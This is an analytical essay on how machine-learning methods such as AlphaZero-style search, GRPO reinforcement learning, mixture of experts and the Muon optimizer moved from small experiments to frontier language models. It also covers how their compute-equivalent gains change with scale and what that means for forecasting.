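*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from random weights and using no human games. For any position, its neural network estimates who will win and which moves are promising. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. Training then teaches the network to predict the moves the search preferred and the results of the games. As the network improves, so does the search, which then provides better training examples. In chess, AlphaZero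 beat the leading conventional program, Stockfish, while examining only 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

A developer can give a program of this kind more computation by training the network for longer or by letting it search more before each move. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how one can replace the other in Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. He chose Hex because changing the size of the board makes the game easier or harder. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, which took about 500 hours on single consumer GPUs.

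His main finding was that results on small boards predicted results on larger ones. While a player was still improving, ten times as much training compute added about 500 points to its Elo rating, the scale that chess players use. A player with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two-thirds of the games. He then varied the amount of search on the largest board. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a player needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well, until it needed none. Jones had not expected computation during play to replace computation during training so easily. He concluded that it could because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them.

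*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, so this part of the result was not specific to Hex. Applying it to language was harder because a game has fixed rules and a definite winner, while most questions people ask a language model have no answer that a program can check. Mathematics and programming are exceptions, but even there a model must be able to get some answers right before it can earn a reward to learn from.

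By 2024 such models existed. OpenAI released o1, which produced long traces of reasoning, and in January 2025 DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which explains how to train a model of this kind. DeepSeek began with a version called R1-Zero. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and a program rewards those with the correct final result and the required format. The training algorithm, GRPO, then compares each answer's reward *r* with the rest of its group:

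*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose all 16 answers have the right format but only four are correct, and a correct result earns one point. Each correct answer then gets a value of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in correct answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely. DeepSeek did not show R1-Zero any examples of human reasoning at this stage. During training, the model's answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and to 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers.

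Like AlphaZero, R1-Zero learns from its own attempts and does better when it uses more computation on a problem. But R1 does not use tree search. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's own papers, reports that DeepSeek tried tree search and abandoned it early. DeepSeek gave two reasons. A language model can continue a text in vastly more ways than a player can continue a game, and when the developers limited how far the search could branch, the model tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needs a network that can judge unfinished answers, and DeepSeek found it very difficult to train a good one.

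R1 therefore uses its extra computation to write a longer text, not to run a separate program that explores alternatives. R1-Zero also began with a model that had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas AlphaZero began with random weights. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so the finished R1 relied on people even more. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning, one stage of which used about 800,000 examples.

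R1's training method does derive directly from other game research, through an algorithm called PPO. John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PPO in 2017 and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI later used it to train language models on human preferences. DeepSeek then developed GRPO, a simpler version that needs less computing power, and used it to train R1. Nobody outside OpenAI can trace the origins of o1 in the same way, because the company has published too little about how it trained the model.

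A forecaster who read Jones in 2021 and concluded that language models might trade training compute for longer thinking would have been right three to four years in advance. A more specific prediction, that they would do it with AlphaZero's tree search, would have been wrong about R1. The exchange rate of ten to fifteen was measured in Hex, and nothing in the study suggested that it would hold for language. Tree search could still reach frontier models if their developers adopt the proposal in *DeepSearch* (2025) to bring Monte Carlo tree search back into the training of reasoning models.

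### Mixture of experts

In 1991 Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Hinton published *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, which described a way to divide a task among several small networks. Each "expert" gives its own answer, and a gating network sets how much weight each answer gets for a given input. The researchers tested the method on distinguishing a few spoken vowels. The experiment had no apparent connection to language models, and the method did not yet let most of the experts stay idle, which is its main attraction today.

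Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, turned the mixture into a layer that developers could insert into a larger network. If *Eᵢ*(*x*) is the output of the *i*-th expert for the input *x*, and *G*(*x*)*ᵢ* is the weight that the gating network gives it, the output of the layer is

*y* = Σᵢ *G*(*x*)*ᵢ* *Eᵢ*(*x*)

The important change was to set all but the few largest weights to zero. An expert with a weight of zero contributes nothing, so the computer doesn't need to run it. A model can then have room to store a lot of knowledge in a very large number of parameters while using only a small fraction of them for each word.

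Other researchers had suggested running only part of a network, and Shazeer and colleagues list the reasons it had not worked well in practice. GPUs are much better at arithmetic than at choosing between branches of a program. When a batch of examples is split among many experts, each expert receives too few to use a chip efficiently. Moving data between chips can take longer than the calculation. Researchers had also been testing the idea on sets of at most 600,000 images, which contain too little information to train billions of parameters. The team solved the first three problems mainly through engineering, such as pooling examples from many chips so that each expert received more of them, and the last by turning to language, where there was much more data.

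The gating network also tended to choose the same few experts, which then received more training, improved faster and were chosen even more often. A penalty for uneven use kept the other experts active.

The team tested the layer in a recurrent network on a standard text dataset of about 829 million words. A model with 4,096 experts, four of which were used for each word, had 24 percent lower perplexity than models that used the same amount of computation. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. After ten passes through the data, the model also slightly outperformed the best published model, with a perplexity of 34.1 compared with 34.7, while using 6 percent as much computation per word. The largest model in the paper had 137 billion parameters.

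Five months later, Vaswani and colleagues, including Shazeer, reported that their smaller Transformer scored 27.3 on English-to-German translation, compared with 26.0 for the mixture-of-experts model, with about a sixth of the training compute. Mixtures of experts could still be useful despite the lower score, because they and attention concern different parts of a network. Attention moves information between tokens, while experts can replace the layers that process each token separately. Developers later combined the two, and by the end of 2025, according to Raschka, open-weight language models had more or less converged on the combination.

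That was 34 years after the paper by Jacobs and his colleagues and eight years after the one by Shazeer and colleagues. The 2017 paper uses the experts and the gating network from the earlier work and cites it as the origin of the approach. But the 2017 version, with idle experts, is the one that spread in the 2020s, so the eight-year figure is more useful to a forecaster.

### How long the methods took and who expected it

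| Method | Lag | Missing ingredient | Signal at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks for vision | 23 years to AlexNet, 28 to the Transformer | Labelled data and computation | Near-human results on digits, then wins in small image contests from 2011 |
| Attention | 4 years to GPT | A design that GPUs could run in parallel, and pretraining | No loss of quality on long sentences in 2014, better translation for less compute in 2017 |
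| Human preferences | 5 years to InstructGPT | Language models that could write usable text | Complex behaviour from about an hour of human feedback |
| Search in games (resemblance to R1, not descent) | 7 years from AlphaZero, 4 from Jones | Capable base models and answers that a program can check | A regular trade-off between training and search |
| Mixture of experts | 34 years from the first paper, 8 from the sparse version | Idle experts, large text collections and fast links between chips | Better language modelling with 6 percent of the computation |

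The column of missing ingredients is much easier to fill in now than it was at the time. Many researchers in the 1980s and 1990s concluded that deep networks were too hard to train, and it became clear only later that the networks had needed more data and computing power. Bahdanau and colleagues identified the fixed-length summary as a bottleneck, but not recurrence as the next one. Shazeer and colleagues are the exception, because they published a list of obstacles along with solutions to them.

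Researchers working on two of these methods predicted in writing that the methods would matter for language. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues stated a goal of training a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words, which they thought "should be possible by adding more hardware". DeepSeek has since trained DeepSeek-V4 on far more text. The 2017 paper on human preferences gave a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg as examples of goals that are hard to specify. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues wrote that learning rewards for language was a key to making reinforcement learning practical and safe in the real world, and InstructGPT followed less than three years after that.

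The predictions about vision were correct but narrower, and none of them concerned language. Le Cun and colleagues wrote in 1989 that their network had scaled far better than results on small artificial problems suggested, and they expected the method to work on larger tasks, such as reading letters as well as digits. In 2012 the AlexNet team predicted that their results would improve if they simply waited for faster GPUs and bigger datasets. Within three years, better hardware, deeper networks and other technical advances had cut the error rate by another factor of three.

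The importance of attention and of the Hex study became clear only in hindsight. The 2014 paper proposed attention to improve recurrent translation systems, not to replace recurrence. Jones hoped other researchers could learn about large problems from small ones, as he had, but the further tests he proposed were on other games. The people who did take AlphaZero as a model for language had a specific prediction, which failed when DeepSeek tested it.

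The two successful predictions about language came from people at Google and OpenAI who had the means to carry them out, so they were closer to announced plans than to forecasts by outsiders. Both also came late, after the methods had already worked on text. The lags are much shorter when measured from each method's first success on text. Preference learning took less than three years from its first use on a language model to InstructGPT, and mixtures of experts took eight years from the 2017 results to general use in open-weight models. Both still took longer than the optimizer Muon, which went from a 2024 proposal to use in DeepSeek-V4 in about two years.

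## How a method's advantage changes with scale

All five methods became important at scales far beyond their first tests. Similarly, a new preprint may report results from models with a few million parameters, but a forecaster wants to know how the method would perform in a flagship model trained with at least a million times as much compute. One careful small test is not enough to predict this, because the advantage has grown with scale for some of the most important methods and has shrunk or reversed for others.

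### Compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to match an old one, as a function of compute, *f*(*C*), rather than as a single number. The new method trained with compute *C*/*f*(*C*) performs as well as the old method trained with *C*. A value of 2 means the new method needs half as much compute, and a value below 1 means it needs more.

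The function follows from the two methods' scaling laws, which are fitted curves relating a model's error to its compute. These curves are often close to power laws, in which every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same proportion. Suppose the old method's error is *aC*^(−*α*) and the new method's is *bC*^(−*β*). "Error" here means the part of the loss (the average error in predicting the next token) that more training can remove. The rest comes from the unpredictability of the text itself and is the same for both methods. Matching performance then requires

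*b*(*C*/*f*)^(−*β*) = *aC*^(−*α*)

and solving for *f* gives

*f*(*C*) = (*a*/*b*)^(1/*β*) · *C*^(1 − *α*/*β*)

If the two exponents are equal, *C* cancels and the gain is constant, so a test at any one scale gives the gain at every other scale. If the new method's exponent is larger, its gain keeps growing with compute. The constants *a* and *b* then only determine where the two curves cross.

For example, if *α* is 0.10, *β* is 0.12, and the curves cross at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, then *f*(*C*) = (*C*/10¹⁸)^(1/6).

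| Old method's compute (FLOPs) | *f*(*C*) | Compute the new method needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 0.32 | About 3 times more |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 | The same |
| 10²¹ | 3.2 | About 3 times less |
| 10²⁴ | 10 | 10 times less |

A researcher limited to runs of 10¹⁵, 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOPs would find that the new method's error is about 15, 10 and 5 percent higher than the old method's. The only sign that the new method will later succeed is that this gap shrinks as compute increases. A comparison at a single scale would not show that trend, and a little noise in the results could hide it.

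Now suppose that the shallower curve belongs to the new method and the steeper one to the baseline. At 10¹⁵ FLOPs the new method matches the baseline with a quarter of the compute, which would make an impressive preprint. At 10²⁴ it needs 16 times more. (These figures aren't the mirror image of those in the table because *C* now refers to the other curve.)

Which of two methods works better can depend on how much compute is available. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how well an attempt will turn out. With little compute, the critic can reduce the number of attempts needed by enough to make up for the compute used to train it. With a lot of compute, GRPO, which has no critic, can match PPO while using less compute. On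 harder tasks, GRPO also needed larger batches of attempts to catch up, so a team with little compute and a hard task could easily reject it.

Data filtering may follow the opposite pattern. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, cites a paper in which filtering improved models trained with little compute but became less useful as compute grew. According to that paper, it is best not to filter at all when there is enough compute.

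### How much past progress depended on scale

Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain an earlier estimate of how much language-model training had improved. In 2024 Anson Ho of Epoch AI and his colleagues compared hundreds of published models and concluded that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, halving it roughly every eight months. Because the estimate came from comparing published models, it didn't show which inventions were responsible.

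The researchers first ran ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, and applying it before each layer's main operation instead of after it gave a 1.87x gain. A newer form of normalisation gave only 1.09x. The optimizer AdamW gave 1.67x over the simpler method it replaced, a newer way to represent word order gave 1.44x, and a newer function inside each layer gave 1.17x. The schedule for changing the size of the training steps made a difference of less than 5 percent.

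Such gains combine to less than their product. All the changes together, including the switch from an LSTM to a Transformer, gave 7.9x, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7x. For the changes made after 2017 alone, the figures were 1.33x and 3.55x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than in its original car. An ablation that removes one part from a well-matched package can therefore exaggerate that part's contribution. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, though, because the post-2017 gain rises from 1.33x to 2.7x when individual training runs are compared instead of fitted curves. In either case, a forecaster who reads ten preprints each reporting a 20 percent saving shouldn't multiply the savings together.

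The second step tested whether the gains change with scale. The researchers trained modern Transformers, "retro" Transformers without four of the later improvements, and LSTMs. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, so the largest was about a thousandth of the size that Pan treated as large. The modern and retro Transformers had nearly the same scaling exponents, 0.093 and 0.089, which suggests that the four improvements give about the same benefit at every scale. The LSTMs had an exponent of only 0.067. They needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformers to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times.

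At 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, which the study takes as the compute of a notable model in 2023, the extrapolated total gain over the LSTM is 3,360x. The switch to the Transformer contributes 352x, and the Chinchilla correction to how developers divided their compute contributes 3.7x. Everything else contributes 2.6x, mostly from mixtures of experts, for which the study uses a 2x figure from other studies. Because these factors multiply, their shares are compared using logarithms. By that measure, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 percent of the total gain.

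The improvement was much smaller at small scales. At around 10¹⁵ FLOPs, it was about 76x, which combines the 7.9x from the tested changes with rough estimates for mixtures of experts, datasets and tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens). A university group that trained small models throughout the period would therefore have seen only a small part of the largest companies' progress.

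The Transformer beat the LSTM at every scale in the experiments. Extending the fitted curves downwards suggests that the LSTM would do better only below about 10¹³ FLOPs, which is too little compute for a serious test of a language model. Small experiments would therefore have shown that the Transformer was the better design, but would have greatly understated how much better it would become.

### The Chinchilla correction

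The Chinchilla correction is a better example of an improvement that small tests could miss. A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues published a rule for balancing the two. For each tenfold increase in compute, it made the model about 5.4 times larger but used only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow at about the same rate, or roughly 3.2 times each, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it.

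The corrected rule's advantage over Kaplan's grows with compute, according to the formulas in the study by Gundlach and colleagues. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs the two rules perform almost identically, so even a perfect comparison at that scale would not have revealed the error. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, Kaplan's rule calls for a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens of text. The corrected rule calls for about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, and it can reach the same loss with 3.7 times less compute. At 10²⁴ FLOPs it needs about 18 times less. These savings assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly before the correction, and nobody knows how many did.

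Kaplan's rule was itself extrapolated from small models. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the size of those models and partly to two details of the analysis. Kaplan and colleagues had left the parameters that convert tokens into numbers out of their parameter counts, and they had used the same warm-up length in every training run. A scaling law can therefore fit small experiments well and still lead researchers to train their largest models inefficiently.

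### Extrapolating from tiny models

The same danger applies to the 3,360x figure. The LSTM experiments stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so the estimate for 2023 depends on extending a curve to about 100,000 times more compute than the experiments used. An earlier version of the study extended the curve to 10²³ FLOPs and estimated a gain of more than 20,000x. Epoch AI described that step as "heroically extrapolating".

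Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total gain depends on the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents. Changing that difference by a quarter in either direction, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs as measured, gives a total gain of between 485x and 35,860x. If the curves aren't fixed at a measured point, the range is 17x to 2.16 million. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction still account for most of the gain in every case, so the study supports its claim about where progress came from much better than it supports any particular total.

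The size of the gap also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. According to the fitted curves, an early Transformer would need about 230 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, but an LSTM would need about 1,400 times more compute to match a Transformer trained with that amount. The study defines *f*(*C*) by fixing the LSTM's compute, but its figures for 2023 are consistent with fixing the Transformer's.

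There may also be better ways to train an LSTM. The researchers found little published work on scaling LSTMs, compared with years of work on scaling Transformers. They say a thorough search for better settings at every size might narrow the gap or even change the exponent. Their own experiments were also small, taking three days on eight graphics chips, so their argument that small experiments can mislead applies to their results too.

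### How fast algorithms have improved

Scale-dependent methods complicate any claim about the speed of progress. If a company adopts the Transformer and then only trains larger ones for years, each model will look more efficient than the last when compared with an LSTM of equal performance, even though nobody has invented anything. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models would appear to improve by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but not relative to ordinary Transformers.

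Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this distortion is small in companies' own estimates, because they probably compare each model with one from a few months or a year earlier. In his invented example, a company's 2026 model uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, and matching it with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶, so the gain is about 3.3x. If the company instead tested the 2026 methods with the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOPs, it would measure a gain of 2.5x. The distortion is much larger over a decade, when the baseline is an LSTM and compute has grown by many orders of magnitude.

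Ho's estimate also has a wide 95 percent interval, from 1.5x to 64x a year, and it relies on the assumption that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. Writing for Epoch AI in early 2026, Ho called one criticism of that assumption potentially "devastating" because it implies that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. He still guessed that progress had reached about 10x a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x, once better data and post-training were included.

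Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives a much lower estimate for one part of this progress, the core learning algorithms (architectures, optimizers and similar components). He estimates that they have improved by perhaps 10x since 2018, or about 30 percent a year, not counting the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He gets the 10x by combining gains of 2x or 3x from mixtures of experts, less than 1.5x from the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and about 2x from those they didn't. Byrnes puts better data, longer texts, more efficient use of chips and reinforcement learning in separate categories, and thinks several of them were very important.

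As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He suggests that the 600-fold saving might consist of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from core algorithms, 2.5x from engineering and 8x from better data. Many other combinations of factors would also multiply to 600.

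Byrnes, who describes himself as far from an expert, raised his estimate from 3–5x to 10x after readers objected. One commenter listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. Gundlach replied that the study covered only the period up to mid-2023 and that several of the later techniques were important. Another commenter pointed out that Ho's data included models trained with similar compute in different years, which should in principle make it possible to separate the effect of new ideas from that of growing scale. In practice, the commenter added, compute and date are so closely correlated that the results are very noisy.

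A more direct experiment supports a modest figure for small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public model designs and training methods from different years, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, with public datasets from the same period. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. By 2025, better model designs and training methods had given a gain of 3.7x, and better data a gain of 12x. Those gains would multiply to 44x, but the joint estimate of 1.57x a year comes to about 15x over the six years, or about a third of the product. The ablations by Gundlach and colleagues showed a similar shortfall.

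Patel and Han think their experiment could understate how much architecture research helps larger models and overstate how much filtered data does. Much architecture research has made it possible to train huge networks stably, which is of little use in a small network that was already stable. Small models may also benefit more from filtered data because they have less room to store useless text. The result is consistent with Millidge (2025), *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, though Millidge also saw signs that changes to architectures and optimizers had begun to contribute more than they did from 2022 to 2024.

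These estimates suggest different ways to read a small-scale preprint. If Ho's 3x a year came from a steady stream of inventions that work at every scale, modest gains in small models would be a fair sample of the improvements flagship models will soon use. Gundlach and colleagues imply that most such gains add little and that a change in the slope of the scaling law matters far more than the size of the gain. Byrnes argues that all the core algorithmic work since 2018, apart from the Chinchilla correction, has together achieved less than many individual papers would suggest. If he is right, forecasters should pay at least as much attention to new kinds of data and training. Patel and Han's experiment is a reason to be more sceptical of small-scale results on data filtering than of those on stability.

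The newest data come from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that since early 2026 the loss has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. The data don't show how much of this acceleration came from better methods and how much from more compute. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and moved quickly to larger training runs. This would explain the acceleration without a sudden burst of invention. If gw is right, useful methods had been missing from OpenAI's flagship models because the company had no successful new pretraining run to use them in.

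Pretraining loss also doesn't capture a large part of what made models better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar figures despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. A forecaster who relied on pretraining loss would have seen almost no progress in those years.

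### What small experiments can find

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article for Epoch AI, sorts past advances into those that already help at small scales and those that help only with a lot of compute. Josephson and his colleagues tested several of them on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three advances that help at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5x, whereas earlier research put the Transformer's gain at 10x to 50x at large scales. One of the three, FlashAttention, saves time and memory but no arithmetic, so the 3.5x isn't strictly comparable with the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Josephson's team tested only one model size and relied on published work to judge how each method would scale.

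Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention needs, is his clearest example of an advance that researchers could not fully appreciate at first. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mostly on small models, which had enough memory without it. It also gave no gain in training compute in Josephson's experiment. It became valuable once models were so large that memory limited how developers could run them. A forecaster could have learned more from asking what would become scarce in a larger model than from the benchmark results.

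Josephson concluded that organisations with a lot of compute have a significant advantage in finding the most valuable methods. Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress had not slowed even though few organisations could afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most outside researchers have. Such experiments can show that a method's advantage depends on scale, without a full training run.

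Even inside those companies, a promising method's advantage often disappears at larger scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." This happened with MiniMax's mixture of linear and full attention.

More methods may depend on scale than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of mixtures of experts grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7x at 10²² FLOPs and the other 20x at only 10²⁰, compared with the constant 2x that Gundlach and colleagues used. The two results are too far apart to give a reliable number, but both suggest that a small test would underestimate the method's advantage at larger scales. Forethought also expects reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to depend on scale, because a model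 has to solve some problems before it can learn from its successes, but nobody has measured a function like *f*(*C*) for this kind of training.

Forethought also concludes that a method whose advantage grows with compute becomes easier to notice as experiments get larger. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would clearly beat an LSTM, because it might be 100 times more efficient, compared with 1,000 times for a good one. A neglected method like this is therefore likely to be found eventually, even if nobody remembers the original preprint. But the leading companies will probably run the first experiments large enough to show its advantage, and they publish little about their methods. Outsiders may have only a preprint with mediocre results until the method is already in a flagship model.

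## Two recent small-scale results that reached large models

Some developers do publish their methods, and their reports show how two recent ideas moved from small experiments to very large models. In nine months, the optimizer Muon went from a contest for training small models to training a model with a trillion parameters. The other idea, delta-rule attention, has roots in work from 1991 and replaces some of a Transformer's attention layers to reduce computation.

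### How Muon works

At each training step, backpropagation gives the optimizer a gradient for every weight, which shows how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. AdamW, for about a decade the usual optimizer for large AI systems, handles each weight separately. It keeps one running average of the weight's gradient, *m*, and another of the squared gradient, *v*, and moves the weight by an amount proportional to *m*/√*v*. Weights with large gradients and weights with small ones therefore move by similar amounts.

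Most of a language model's weights belong to matrices, the grids of numbers by which each layer multiplies its input. AdamW ignores this structure, but Muon updates a whole matrix at once. It first adds the new gradient matrix *Gₜ* to a fading sum of earlier gradients, called the momentum:

*Mₜ* = *μMₜ₋₁* + *Gₜ*

Here *μ* is usually 0.95. Any such matrix equals a product *UΣVᵀ*, in which *U* and *V* hold sets of perpendicular directions and *Σ* holds the strength of each direction. Usually a few strong directions dominate. Muon keeps the directions but makes their strengths roughly equal, which gives a matrix *Oₜ* close to *UVᵀ*. This step is the "orthogonalization" in Muon's full name. Muon then changes the weights:

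*Wₜ* = *Wₜ₋₁* − *ηOₜ*

where *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The intuition, according to Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, is that orthogonalization stops the weights from learning along only a few dominant directions. Researchers still disagree about whether this fully explains Muon's success.

Calculating *U* and *V* exactly would take too long. Muon instead uses Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. It shrinks the momentum matrix so that no strength exceeds one, calls the result *X*, and repeats this replacement five times:

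*X* ← 3.4445*X* − 4.7750(*XXᵀ*)*X* + 2.0315(*XXᵀ*)²*X*

Each round leaves the directions unchanged and turns a strength *x* into 3.4445*x* − 4.7750*x*³ + 2.0315*x*⁵. Suppose the matrix has two directions, one ten times as strong as the other. After shrinking, their strengths are about 0.995 and 0.0995, and after five rounds they are 0.70 and 0.71. The result only approximates *UVᵀ*, but greater precision seems to matter little. Liu and colleagues found that ten rounds produced a more accurate matrix but not a better model.

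Muon needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average per weight instead of two. It works only on matrices, so developers still use AdamW for the remaining parameters. They usually also use AdamW for the layers that convert tokens into numbers and back.

### From a speedrun to a trillion parameters

Keller Jordan and several collaborators developed the optimizer Muon in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, started by Jordan, to train a small GPT-style model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. In October 2024 Jordan replaced AdamW with Muon and improved the record speed by 35 percent. The next 12 records, set by seven researchers, all used Muon. AdamW takes less time per step, so any contestant could have set a record by switching back to it if better settings could have made it learn as much from the same text.

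In a larger test described in Jordan's 2024 blog post on Muon, the optimizer trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to the level of the largest GPT-2 in 10 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 13.3 hours for AdamW. Jordan did not know whether Muon would work for models with more than 20 billion parameters, whether developers could spread the orthogonalization across a large cluster, or whether it would help after pretraining. He also wrote that researchers had claimed to beat AdamW with many optimizers, often by huge margins, but that nobody had adopted them. He blamed poorly tuned baselines. According to the blogger varunneal, Jordan has said that he trusts only speedruns.

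By the end of 2024, an observer could have known that Muon had beaten a well-tuned competitor on small models and that new optimizers had a very poor record. This evidence would have justified little more than a modest bet on Muon.

The evidence became much stronger in February 2025, when Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported scaling up Muon. At first, its advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more text. Some weights also grew too large for the chips' low-precision arithmetic to handle accurately. The team added weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and was already part of AdamW. They also found that Muon makes smaller changes to the entries of larger matrices. For a matrix with *A* rows and *B* columns, the typical change is √(1/max(*A*, *B*)), so they multiplied each update by 0.2√max(*A*, *B*). This made the updates about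 as large as AdamW's and let the team reuse the learning rate and weight decay they had tuned for AdamW.

With these changes, they compared the optimizers on five model sizes from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about 52 percent of the training compute. But AdamW's fitted curve was slightly steeper, with an exponent of 0.054 compared with 0.052, which implies that Muon's compute-equivalent gain falls as compute grows. If the curves held at the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs that Moonshot later used to train its Kimi K2 model, the gain would be about 1.4x instead of 2x. Rounding in the two exponents alone could put that figure anywhere between 1.2x and 1.8x.

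Moonshot also used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, and trained an otherwise identical model with AdamW for comparison. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the Muon model scored 37.2 on a programming test, compared with 29.3 for the AdamW model, and 19.8 on a mathematics test, compared with 16.1. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge, and the AdamW model scored higher on one reasoning test, 45.3 to 43.2. Moonshot released the code and the model. A forecaster could now see that a company able to build a flagship model had a working method for training with Muon and had invested in it.

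Serious doubts remained about using Muon on larger models. Jordan had calculated that Muon would add only 0.5 percent to the arithmetic in a training run like that of Llama 3 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. In April 2025, *Dion* (2025) objected that this figure assumes no chip repeats another's work. In Moonshot's implementation, many chips orthogonalized the same matrices, and *Dion* concludes that this repeated computation would slow a run of that size.

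Three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. In its technical report, Moonshot said it trained K2 with MuonClip, a version of Muon that scales down certain attention weights when the attention scores become too large. It reported no sudden jumps in loss while training on 15.5 trillion tokens.

*Dion3* (2026), a later paper from the same line of work as *Dion*, explains how Moonshot got around the problem. The software of the time happened to store the optimizer's data in a way that suited Muon, an arrangement that newer releases have dropped. K2 also consists mostly of small experts, so most of its matrices are small even though it has a trillion parameters, whereas Llama 3 405B has no experts and far larger matrices. Moonshot's way of dividing the model among chips also divided up most of Muon's work. The doubts could therefore be justified for a model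 like Llama without applying to K2. An outsider would have needed to know a lot about training software to see that in advance.

Other Chinese developers also adopted Muon. Z.ai used it for most of GLM-4.5, a 355-billion-parameter model released in the same month as K2, and reported that it converged faster and tolerated larger batches. For GLM-5, in early 2026, Z.ai orthogonalized the weights of each attention head (one of the attention mechanism's parallel units) separately. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* cites GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as confirmation that separate orthogonalization works better.

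DeepSeek-V4 was public by late April 2026, when jianyuh (2026) published notes on its design in *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train*. DeepSeek's model card lists Muon among the model's three key innovations, and *DeepSeek-V4* gives faster convergence and more stable training as the reasons for using it. The company normalizes the attention inputs to keep attention scores from growing too large, and it orthogonalizes in ten rounds instead of five.

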